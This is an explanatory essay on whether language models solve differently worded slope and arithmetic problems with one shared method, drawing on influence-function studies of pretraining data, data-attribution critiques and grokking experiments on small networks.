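# Whether language models generalise across the many phrasings of a math problem

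## What it means to solve one problem in many wordings

The slope of a straight line is the amount by which its height changes for each unit of distance to the right. For any two points on the line, (x1, y1) and (x2, y2), it equals the vertical change divided by the horizontal change:

slope = (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1)

The line through (2, 3) and (6, 11) rises 8 units over a horizontal distance of 4, so its slope is 2. Any other pair of points on that line gives the same slope. A vertical line has no slope because its horizontal change is zero, and division by zero is undefined.

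The California Department of Education's *California Mathematics Framework* requires eighth graders to find a rate of change from a verbal description, two pairs of values, a table and a graph. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer such questions. It is still unsettled whether a model does the same thing when it finds a slope from two points as when it finds that slope from a story about a filling tank.

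### One slope, six wordings

The words, symbols and layout in which someone puts a problem are its wording, or surface form. Here are six wordings with the answer 2:

- Two points: find the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11). The solver subtracts twice and divides.
- A table with 2, 4 and 6 in the x column and 3, 7 and 11 in the y column. Any two rows will do, and then the steps are as before.
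- A story: a tank that fills at a steady rate holds 3 litres after 2 minutes and 11 litres after 6. How fast does it fill? Minutes play the part of x and litres the part of y.
- An equation: 2x − y = 1. Rearranged, this is y = 2x − 1, and the slope is the number in front of x.
- A code function that takes x and returns 2*x − 1. By how much does the output grow when the input grows by one?
- A right angle: a line is perpendicular to another line of slope −1/2. The slopes of two perpendicular lines (neither of them vertical) multiply to −1, so the slope is 2.

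Some of these wordings differ from each other far more than others. The points, the table and the story give the same information in different words. The solver only has to work out which number plays which part, but can still get this wrong, for example by dividing the minutes by the litres, which gives 1/2 instead of 2.

The equation 2x − y = 1 is a new representation that needs other steps, and it doesn't contain the numbers 3, 6 and 11. A solver can rearrange it without using the two-point formula, or can pick two points on the line, such as (0, −1) and (1, 1), and apply the formula to them. The code function allows the same choice, because running it on 2 and 6 returns 3 and 11, which gives two points for the formula.

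The question about perpendicular lines is a different problem. Solving it requires a fact about right angles that none of the other wordings involve, and its answer matches theirs only because the numbers were chosen to make it match. A small change in wording can also produce a different problem. For example, if the question is how much water the same tank holds after 10 minutes, the answer is 19 litres.

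A solution method is a sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every set of numbers in a problem type. A shared method is one solution method that a model uses for several wordings of that type. It is reasonable to look for a shared method behind the points, the table and the tank, but the equation may share only some of the steps. A model that fails on the perpendicular line may simply not know the rule about right angles, which it doesn't need for the tank.

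### How a language model comes to answer at all

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers, with connections of adjustable strength between them. These strengths, or weights, make up nearly all of the model's parameters, and a "7B" model has about seven billion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set them. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and tries to predict each next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). After its mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Post-training then refines the model, for instance on examples of good answers or with rewards for correct ones. Developers don't program in the slope formula, so whatever the model can do with slopes, it learned from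 examples.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but its internal activity (the values its units take while it processes a text) changes from one question to the next. Two wordings of the slope problem go through the same parameters but can produce quite different activity, and much of the evidence about shared methods comes from comparing the activity each wording produces.

Many models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. For the example, it might be "11 − 3 = 8, 6 − 2 = 4, 8/4 = 2". The model predicts each line from the text so far, including the lines it has already written. It can therefore reword a problem before solving it, for instance by restating the tank story as two points.

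### Four hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that the question, or a near copy of it, appeared in the pretraining data and the model stored the answer in its parameters. *Artificial Addition*, an essay written as a fable, describes a world whose pocket calculators work this way. Experts have typed in a giant table of sums for starting values from zero to one hundred, and the calculators look up answers in it.

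Or the model might have a separate template for each wording, where a template is a solution method that works for new numbers but not for new words. It could have one routine for "the line through (…, …) and (…, …)" and an unrelated one for problems about tanks, both correct.

On a third view, the model processes each wording differently at first, then solves the problem with a shared method. In the tank story, it would pick out 2, 3, 6 and 11 and assign them their roles. It would then do the same computation as if it had been given the two points.

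The last hypothesis is that the model uses a patchwork of partly shared rules of thumb, and it has the most direct support from work on simpler sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced basic arithmetic in several language models to a sparse set of neurons, each of which implements a simple heuristic, such as becoming active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No single heuristic gives the answer, but together they account for most of the models' accuracy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) draw a general picture from findings like this one, in which a model's output comes from coalitions of parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability and may reinforce or suppress each other. For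 slope, one such rule might settle only the sign of the answer and another its rough size.

A model that relies on a patchwork of heuristics could still have a shared method, because the same heuristics could work for several wordings of a problem. The shared method would then be that set of heuristics rather than the formula found in textbooks.

### Counting the questions

If each of the four coordinates is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101 × 101 × 101 × 101 = 104,060,401 possible two-point questions. Having that many questions weakens the case for stored answers a good deal.

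In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) put slope questions to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used that same range, 0 to 100, according to their own summary of the work. They also avoided answers that are fractions. Leaving out those and vertical lines still leaves about 8.7 million possible questions.

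A table of the answers to all 104 million questions would fit in the model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models of the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. At 3.6 bits, a model with seven billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits. The answers include roughly 12,000 different slopes, so 14 bits are enough to record each one, and the full table would take about 1.5 billion bits, or 6% of the model's capacity.

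A model can memorise only the questions and answers that appeared in its training text, and it seems very unlikely that people have written out the slope for most pairs of points on a 101-by-101 grid. Even if they had, memorising those slopes would not help with questions about tanks. Ruis and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model answered at least 80% of a set of 100 questions correctly, and recitation is a poor explanation for such a score.

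Hector Levesque used a more extreme count in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room argument. He considers a person who knows nothing about addition but adds up lists of twenty ten-digit numbers by following a book. A book that listed every sum would need 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe, so it would be impossible to make, whereas the slope table is only improbable.

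Stored steps are harder to rule out than stored answers. There are only 10,201 ways to subtract one coordinate from another, and 40,200 ways to divide one of the resulting differences by a nonzero one. A model could store each of these as a separate fact, but it would still need some way to put the steps in order. Whether that counts as retrieval depends partly on how the word is defined.

Storing a template takes very little of a language model's capacity. *Slope Across the Curriculum* (Nagle and Moore-Russo, 2014) uses a list of eleven ways in which students and teachers conceive of slope, including the ratio of rise to run, a rate of change, the coefficient m in y = mx + b, and the steepness of a real object such as a wheelchair ramp. A model with billions of parameters could easily store eleven templates, or several hundred, and textbooks are full of worked examples for the common ones.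 The number of templates needed therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether models use many methods or one.

However, it is hard to say what counts as one wording. A template for problems about tanks is of little use if it fails when the tank becomes a bathtub, but the more such changes it tolerates, the more it resembles a reading stage followed by a general method. The two hypotheses are clearly distinct only when the wordings differ greatly, as a table and a story do.

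### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Training documents behind an answer | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | High on questions met in training, poor on new numbers | A few documents that contain the very question and its answer, different for each question | No sign of the intermediate results 8 and 4 |
| One template per wording | High for any numbers in a familiar wording, poor in an unfamiliar one | Worked examples in that wording, which help with all numbers but not with other wordings | Separate sets of units, so that disabling one leaves the other wordings intact |
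| Reading stage and shared method | High wherever the reading succeeds; slips in the calculation recur in every wording | Worked examples in any wording, which help with all of them | Different early activity, then the same units doing the same job |
| Patchwork | Uneven across both numbers and wordings | Partial overlap between wordings | Some units in common, with a mix that shifts from question to question |

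Evidence can rule out one row of this table while leaving two or three others possible. Ruis and colleagues contrast retrieval, in which a few specific documents contribute heavily to an answer, with a generalisable strategy, in which many documents each contribute a little and contribute similarly to many questions. Finding the second pattern is evidence against stored answers. But if all the questions share a wording, we would expect that pattern just as much from a template as from a shared method.

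Tests on a model's internal activity can be more direct. Researchers can disable the units that two wordings share and see whether both answers fail, or copy activity from a run on one wording into a run on another (patching) and see whether this restores the right answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies both tests to arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code. The shared units in that study are heuristic neurons, so a model can use the same units across wordings and still rely on a patchwork of heuristics.

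### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Equal scores on two wordings don't show whether a model uses the same method for both. A model that gets 93% of the two-point questions and 93% of the tank questions right could be using a shared method, or two unrelated templates with about as many good examples of each in the training text. Unequal scores don't settle the question either. If a model extracts the givens correctly from 95% of the two-point questions and 70% of the tank questions, then applies a shared method that calculates correctly 98% of the time, it will score about 93% and 69% despite using the same method for both.

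de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, give the general reason: infinitely many internal mechanisms are compatible with any one behaviour, so a right answer does not guarantee that the model reached it in the right way. The introduction to *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) makes a similar point about training, which constrains how a network maps inputs to outputs but generally not how it does so internally.

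This has been observed in a small case, modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), networks can learn either of two algorithms for this task. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm stays on the circumference and has to multiply its inputs together. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then determines which slice that point is in. This step needs only absolute values, which ordinary network layers compute easily.

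Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, and differ only in low-level detail. Whether two computations count as the same method therefore depends on how much detail the comparison includes. For example, calculating a slope as (11 − 3)/(6 − 2) or as (3 − 11)/(2 − 6) involves different arithmetic, but most people would call both the same method. Finding the slope of 2x − y = 1 from two points on the line has much less in common with rearranging the equation into y = 2x − 1, so calling these one method would obscure some of the difference.

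Two internal states that lead a model to the same answer may lead to different answers to a follow-up question. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) record a model's internal state after it has processed some text, and only then choose what to ask next. For example, a model might work out that a line has slope 2 from points on the line or from its right angle with another line, but only the first state could also be used to find where the line crosses the y-axis.

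Across tasks on relations, short programs and proofs, Ma and colleagues found that a single code serving all the follow-up operations described the states of two models more economically than separate codes did. They also tried the procedure on 16 small networks whose organisation they had built in. It classified 14 correctly, but it mistook one network with separate workspaces for one with a shared workspace, which is the error to worry about here. In the two models, several operations appear to draw on one state, which is not quite the same as several wordings leading to one method.

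Researchers have traditionally checked whether a model has learned a method, rather than memorised answers, by testing it on questions kept out of training. Pretraining datasets now contain trillions of tokens, so developers can no longer be sure that the test questions were excluded, and many standard tests turn out to be partly in the data. This is called contamination, and it covers close rewordings as well as exact copies. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which reworded test questions got past filters that look for matching runs of words and still affected scores. This is especially a problem for studies of wording, because a model that has already seen the reworded version will appear to generalise. Ruis and colleagues therefore estimated which training documents had shaped the answers.

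## Which training documents shape a model's slope answers

Ruis and colleagues released their study in November 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR the following April. They wanted to know which pretraining documents had made the two Cohere models more likely to give their slope answers, and whether those documents contained the answers or a procedure for finding them. In their summary, the first author recalls expecting to find stored answers.

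### From retraining to an influence score

The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to train the model twice, with and without the document, and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute for a model with billions of parameters. Influence functions estimate the outcome of that experiment from a single trained model.

Suppose that a training document x gets a small extra weight, ε. The best values of the model's parameters, θ*, then shift at the rate

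dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's loss on the document, which is large when the model predicts the text badly. The gradient ∇L(x) is how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for the fact that a new document can't move the parameters far in a direction where this loss curves sharply, because the loss on the other documents would rise quickly.

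A model with one parameter shows how the formula works. Suppose the model predicts the same number every time, and training minimises its average squared error on 99 numbers with a mean of 4, which sets the parameter to 4. Suppose we then add the number 10 to the data. The gradient of the squared error on the new number is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12 and the curvature is 2, so the formula moves the parameter by 12/2 = 6 per unit of weight. The new number has a weight of 1/99, the same as each original number, which gives an estimate of 4 + 6/99, or about 4.061. Retraining on all 100 numbers gives (99 × 4 + 10)/100 = 4.06.

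The last step leads from the parameters to an answer. If f is the log-probability of the answer that the model wrote, the influence of document x on it is

I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. Scores are high when training on the document would push the parameters in much the same direction as training on the answer.

For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. Ruis and colleagues replace it with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Roger Grosse and colleagues scaled EK-FAC up to models with 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its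 outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of H would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 32 million in total.

A score of 1 means that the document raised the log-probability of the answer by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Long answers contain more text for a document to influence, so Ruis and colleagues make scores comparable by dividing each one by the answer's information content, −log p, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If an answer contains 20 nats and a document has a raw score of 0.5, the document's influence is 0.025 per nat.

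They also tested, by retraining, whether examples with high influence scores affect a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and trained again. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed those with the highest scores. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but the same check on pretraining data would have taken far too much compute.

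### The questions and the documents

Even with EK-FAC, ranking an entire pretraining collection for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore drew six examples at random from every batch of training text, which gave them 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Both models had learned from the same data. For each of them, the researchers scored all 5 million documents against 100 questions:

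- 20 slope questions, the same ones for both models.
- 20 questions on a second mathematical task. The 7B model got two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model got linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91.
- 40 factual questions, of which each model answered half correctly.
- 20 control questions that resemble the others but require neither calculation nor recall. One gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for the slope. Another gives the height of a mountain on an invented planet and asks how tall it is.

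The factual questions show how retrieval appears in influence function scores, since a model can only learn the height of Mount Everest from text that mentions it. The score for each mathematical question covers the model's full response, including its chain of thought.

### Formulas near the top, answers mostly absent

Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 of 5 million (the top 0.002%) for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. One is a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1) to find the equation of a line through two points. Another is a multiple-choice question about the angle a line makes with the x-axis, in which that formula is the correct option.

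Ruis and colleagues found 20 such documents by hand, 7 with code and 13 with equations. Only eight of them appeared in the 35B model's top 100 lists, but they appeared 51 times, or about six times each on average. For the 7B model, 18 documents appeared 38 times, or about twice each. The larger model's answers apparently depended on a small set of documents that helped with questions using many different numbers.

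The researchers also had a larger model, Command R+, label how each of the top 500 documents related to its question. For the 7B model's slope questions, it labelled about 73% of the documents as similar arithmetic on similar numbers. It found a verbal explanation of how to get the slope of an equation in 39%, and code that calculates the slope between two points in 16%. The labels are rough (the researchers discarded one that Command R+ applied to almost everything), but they matter for the question of wording because all the questions give two points, while some of the documents that helped with them explain how to get the slope from an equation or calculate it in code.

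Ruis and colleagues looked for stored answers in the top 500 documents for each question. For mathematical questions, they accepted an answer even if its steps were scattered over several documents. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the mathematical questions. According to their summary, these percentages count only the questions that the models got right, so the factual percentages represent only 11 and 6 questions.

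The 7.4% consists of two arithmetic questions, and none of the hits were slope questions. For one of the two, (5 − 3) × 12, the step 5 − 3 = 2 appears in a worksheet on the order of operations. That worksheet is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it probably ranks highly for some reason other than that one subtraction.

An answer can have influence in this study only if the sample contains it, so Ruis and colleagues also searched part of the wider sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found a step of the answer in a document outside the top 500. For the slope questions and linear equations together, they found only three such steps. The comparison with facts is therefore fairly convincing for arithmetic, but for slope the search found few steps that could have ranked high.

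Another count supports the same conclusion, though less strongly for the larger model. With the 7B model, 9 of 43 documents containing a step of a mathematical answer were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 documents containing a factual answer. With the 35B model, the numbers were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17.

### Could the sample have missed the important documents?

Ruis and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The models may retrieve steps from documents too rare to appear in a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, whereas text about Mount Everest is common enough to appear. If the full collection had a trillion tokens, the sample would be a quarter of one percent of it, and a worked solution that occurred ten times in the collection would have about a 2.5% chance of appearing in the sample.

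Ruis and colleagues also found that the influence per nat was larger for a typical factual question than for a mathematical one, and varied more from one factual question to another. They infer that the models draw on a broad set of documents when they calculate and depend less on each one. But the influence would also look low if the documents that mattered most were missing.

With the 35B model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top-ranked documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because calculation might draw on many documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, and they also consider noise as an explanation. For one slope question, the most influential document was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

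Ruis and colleagues answer the objection about rare documents by pointing to the relevance of the top documents, the correlations between questions, and the steps that appeared in the sample but had little influence. They add that retrieval from rare text would be a strange way to learn to subtract small numbers. The relevance of the top documents is the weakest of these arguments, because slope formulas could rank highest even if the sample lacked better documents. The large number of possible slope questions is a stronger argument against retrieval of whole answers, though it doesn't rule out stored subtractions.

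### Correlated scores and what they say about wording

Each question in the study has a list of 5 million influence scores, and the correlation between two lists shows whether the same documents help and harm both answers. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In their central result, Ruis and colleagues found positive correlations between many questions on the same mathematical task. They found mostly no correlation between factual questions, with an average of 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model.

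Ruis and colleagues describe the correlations as highly significant, but with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.003 would be significant. A comparison with unrelated questions is more informative. For the 35B model, no slope question correlated at more than 0.30 with any question of another kind, while 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions exceeded that level. For the 7B model, 120 of 190 pairs exceeded the corresponding level. Only 34 of 190 pairs did so for linear equations, where they conclude that superficial features explain most of the correlation.

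So the same documents tend to help a model find slopes for different numbers. It is unclear whether they would also help with different wording, because the wording of the slope questions hardly varies. All six that appear in the paper use the words "What is the slope of the line passing through the points" and differ only in the coordinates that follow. The paper describes the full set as 20 examples like these on different points. The examples include no tables, equations or word problems about tanks, so the correlations could reflect either a template for this wording or a method that also works for other phrasings.

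What does vary is the layout of the models' answers, and it seems to matter a good deal. Ruis and colleagues print several pairs of questions with their correlations:

| Pair of questions | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two slope questions with answers that are identical except for the numbers | 35B | 0.89 |
| Two slope questions with the same result, −22, where one answer has fewer line breaks | 7B | 0.55 |
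| Two slope questions, on average | 7B | 0.32 |
| Two controls that give a number of children or marbles and then ask for it | 7B | 0.38 |
| A slope question and the control that gives the slope as −22, on average | 7B | 0.05 |

The change of format may not be the only reason the correlation is 0.89 in the first row and 0.55 in the second, because the two pairs come from different models. For the 7B model, 0.55 is well above the average for slope questions. Its highest correlation between two slope questions was 0.88, so the format may well explain part of the difference, but these two examples can't show how much. The paper also prints two quite different answers from the 7B model to one of the second row's questions, which makes it harder to tell what the correlation compares.

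The formula for influence suggests why layout has such an effect. For a given model and document, the scores for two questions differ only through ∇f, the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which sums contributions from every token the model wrote. In the pair with a correlation of 0.89, both answers state the formula in words, repeat the points, substitute the numbers and close with the same sentence. Since most of the tokens are the same, the two gradients are likely to be similar, and so are all 5 million scores. The correlation could be high even if the few tokens that state the calculated results depended on different documents.

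Ruis and colleagues designed their controls to rule out superficial similarity. In their summary, one slope question correlates at only 0.2 with a control that resembles it, which shows that two questions can both be about slopes without correlating strongly. But the control that gives the slope as −22 gets a short answer that repeats the number, with no points or substitution. A real slope question differs from it in both the text of the answer and the need to calculate, and either difference could explain the low correlation. A stricter control would have an answer with the same layout and length as a real slope answer, but the model would only copy numbers.

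To test the effect of wording, researchers could give the model the same slope problem as two points, a table, a tank story and a code function, then compare the four lists of scores. A high correlation between the scores for the two points and the tank story would be hard to explain if the model used a separate template for each wording. The interpretation would still depend on which part of the answer the researchers scored. If the model first rewrites the tank story as two points, it may then write the same text for both versions, and the shared method would lie at least partly in the written working.

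Researchers could refine such a test using Anthropic's work on influence, which reports that a model's bottom and top layers tend to capture detailed wording, while the middle layers respond to more abstract themes. If correlations between the points and tank questions were high in the middle layers and low elsewhere, this would fit a reading stage followed by a shared method. It would also fit two templates that happen to deal with the same topic, so researchers would need evidence from inside the model, such as circuits, to decide between the two explanations.

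### Other limits of the study

The correlations did not extend from one task to another. Solving 5x + 21 = 91 requires subtracting and then dividing, as finding a slope does, but different documents influenced the models' answers on the two tasks. Ruis and colleagues report no evidence that the models generalise from one type of problem to a similar one. What the models learned from slope documents seems to be specific to slope, or perhaps to how slope solutions are written.

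The scores for the 7B and 35B models on the same 20 slope questions also had an average correlation of only 0.03, although both models had trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that larger models learn from text with a more abstract relation to the question. *Influence functions why what and how*, an essay on LessWrong, summarises that finding. The texts that influence small models often share short runs of words with the question, while influence in larger models holds up better when the style or even the language changes. If this applies to slope, the larger model is more likely to have a shared method. Its higher correlations and small set of recurring documents are consistent with that.

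EK-FAC also leaves out attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. Ruis and colleagues calculate influence on the feed-forward layers only and treat attention as fixed. The numbers in an answer hardly affected the correlations, and they suggest that attention may determine those numbers. Working out that 2 and 6 are minutes while 3 and 11 are litres requires the model to connect words in different places, so the analysis may omit the part of the network most involved in reading the problem.

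Finally, the study ignores fine-tuning. The answers came from fine-tuned models, but Ruis and colleagues took the document gradients and the curvature from the base models. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities that a model already has. But fine-tuning could also have taught the models to lay out their answers in numbered steps, and layout is one cause of the correlations. A later paper, *Influence functions for efficient data selection in reasoning* (2025), measures how individual chain-of-thought examples used in fine-tuning affect accuracy, and uses the scores to decide which examples to drop.

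### How often the training text contains similar problems

A model that has learned a procedure can still do better on common problems than on rare ones. Ruis and colleagues cite studies of this, including a 2022 study of numerical reasoning by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues and a 2023 study by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. These studies commonly find that a model's reasoning depends on how often similar problems appear in its training data. Ruis and her co-authors don't dispute this finding and claim only that models can, in principle, reason from procedures. They also expect a model to memorise answers that occur often enough.

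The evidence on frequency is more detailed for facts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models answer a question more accurately the more often the two things the question connects, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in the training text. When researchers removed or anonymised such mentions and trained again, the models learned the facts less well. But models sometimes recall a fact even when researchers can't find the two names together anywhere in the data.

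If a model answers more accurately when a problem's numbers or wording are common in its training data, that doesn't show that it retrieves its answers. Common numbers give it more practice in subtraction, and common wordings give it more practice in picking out the numbers, whether it then calculates the answer or retrieves it. It would be more informative to find that extra training examples asking for the slope between two points improve its answers to word problems about tanks.

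### Whether influence scores find the right documents

The formula for influence assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions, and that the standard fixes change what the score estimates. They also question the underlying experiment of removing a single document, because its outcome depends heavily on chance events in training and it can miss the effects of groups of documents. For example, if thousands of pages give the slope formula, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but the model might never learn the formula if all of them were removed. Low influence per document is therefore to be expected for a widely taught procedure.

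Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on GPT-2-type models. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and trained one model with the sentences that had it and another with all of those sentences removed. This was to confirm that the sentences had taught the property. Then they checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. High-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the property. A document about slopes could similarly score high because of how it sets out a worked solution, rather than because it contains the formula.

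Ruis and colleagues contrast the Cohere study's factual results, 55% and 30%, with the much lower figures for mathematics. Sindlinger and colleagues instead cite the same percentages as a sign that influence functions struggle to find the documents that support a fact. Some of the missing documents may not have been in the sample. But if the method overlooks many sources of facts that a model certainly retrieved, it could also overlook sources of stored steps, which would make the low figures for mathematics weaker evidence against retrieval.

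Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by using models small enough to retrain. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. They used a method called MAGIC, which traces a document's effect through the actual steps of training. Over short stretches of training, its scores predicted the effects of removing data and retraining very well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between predicted and observed changes for the larger model. Over the smaller model's full training run, the calculation broke down numerically, and a repaired version reached a correlation of only about 0.2, close to chance.

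Even accurate scores held for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlations between rankings of the same pieces of text ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The correlation of 0.03 between the two Cohere models may therefore have little to do with their sizes, because rankings of individual documents can differ just as much between two training runs of a single small model. Broader patterns, such as which kind of text has the largest effects, did hold across runs.

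Ruis and colleagues found that code was heavily over-represented among the documents with the most influence on mathematical answers. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that cover a lot of programming, had a share of the top 50 that was 50 to 62 times its share of the training data. Yet the bottom of the ranking, which holds the most harmful documents, looked almost the same, and so did the rankings for the control questions.

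Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, which were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful texts as in the data overall. They interpret this to mean that the model is sensitive to such texts, which can strongly help or harm its answers, and that these effects largely cancel. The over-representation of code therefore does not by itself show that code improves slope answers.

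Retraining experiments give more direct evidence, but it is mixed. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter model on code without arithmetic and then on arithmetic, and it solved 130 of 200 test problems. A model that started with web text instead solved 26. Code seems to have prepared the model to learn arithmetic quickly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a comparable effect for recall from a long text, where first training a model on sequences of balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98%.

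Ruis and colleagues recommend that developers focus on text that demonstrates procedures for many kinds of problem, instead of trying to cover every case. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that have most influenced a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

Lee and colleagues addressed the question of wording most closely in an experiment that used arithmetic in four forms. Worked examples listed the operations and results in a fixed layout, verbal procedures described the same calculation in English, code traces wrote it as a short program, and primitive facts were single sums such as 412 + 6 = 418. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding. The test problems reversed the order, for example adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3, and always used the layout of the worked examples.

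Lee and colleagues continued training a partly trained 152-million-parameter model, removing one form at a time from the data. When they removed the same amount of text at random, the model solved 148 of the 200 test problems. It solved about 144 without the verbal procedures, 139 without the code, 126 without the primitive facts and none without the worked examples. The training data still contained the same calculations in English and code, but these did not make up for the missing worked examples.

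This looks like evidence for a template, at least in a model about a fiftieth the size of Cohere's smaller one. But without the worked examples, the model also got no further practice in the layout of the test, and the scoring accepted only exact matches. The model might have done the calculation correctly but failed to write the result in the required form. Testing the same model on problems in English and in code would help separate the two explanations.

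## Small models trained on wordings the researchers chose

Lee and colleagues assembled the arithmetic in their model's training data themselves, so they could remove the worked examples or the code. Other researchers train small networks entirely on examples they have generated, so they know whether a test question, or a rewording of it, appeared in training. They can also track how a network develops a method during training.

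### From memorised answers to a general method

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table for an operation such as division modulo 97 (division on a clock face with 97 hours), then tested them on the missing cells. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so a network could learn how the numbers relate only from the examples. One network, trained on half the table, got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. The researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

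Networks took longer to generalise when they were trained on less of the table, and some never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised their training examples, even with 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns when it groks addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It learned the method that later work calls the Clock algorithm, which has four steps:

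1. Turn each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represent it by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Combine the two angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up the scores for several values of k and choose the answer with the highest total.

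The last step is needed because one value of k hardly separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. A 12-hour clock shows how a second value helps. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so for 9 + 5 the correct answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3 o'clock, score 0.87. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so the correct answer still scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour.

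The network used five values of k. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components for those values, its performance dropped to chance, but when they removed the other components instead, its performance improved slightly.

They could then measure how much the network had relied on these components at each point in training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised answers and did not use the components. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers to the training sums depended increasingly on the components, but it still did badly on new sums. Its performance on new sums jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded. A general method can therefore be well developed before tests on new sums reveal it.

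Nanda and colleagues attribute the change mainly to weight decay, a training rule that pulls every weight towards zero. A network needs larger weights to store thousands of separate sums than to perform one rotation that works for all of them, so once both solutions fit the training examples, weight decay pushes the network towards the rotation. With less weight decay, the network took much longer to generalise. With neither weight decay nor another technique that discourages memorisation, it didn't generalise at all.

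The earlier experiments only partly support this account. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, but their best-known example, the million-step run on division, used no weight decay. Random noise in training may have had a similar effect, since they found that it also helps. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offer a broader explanation based on the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit their training examples, but only networks with weights in a middle range do well on new ones. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables.

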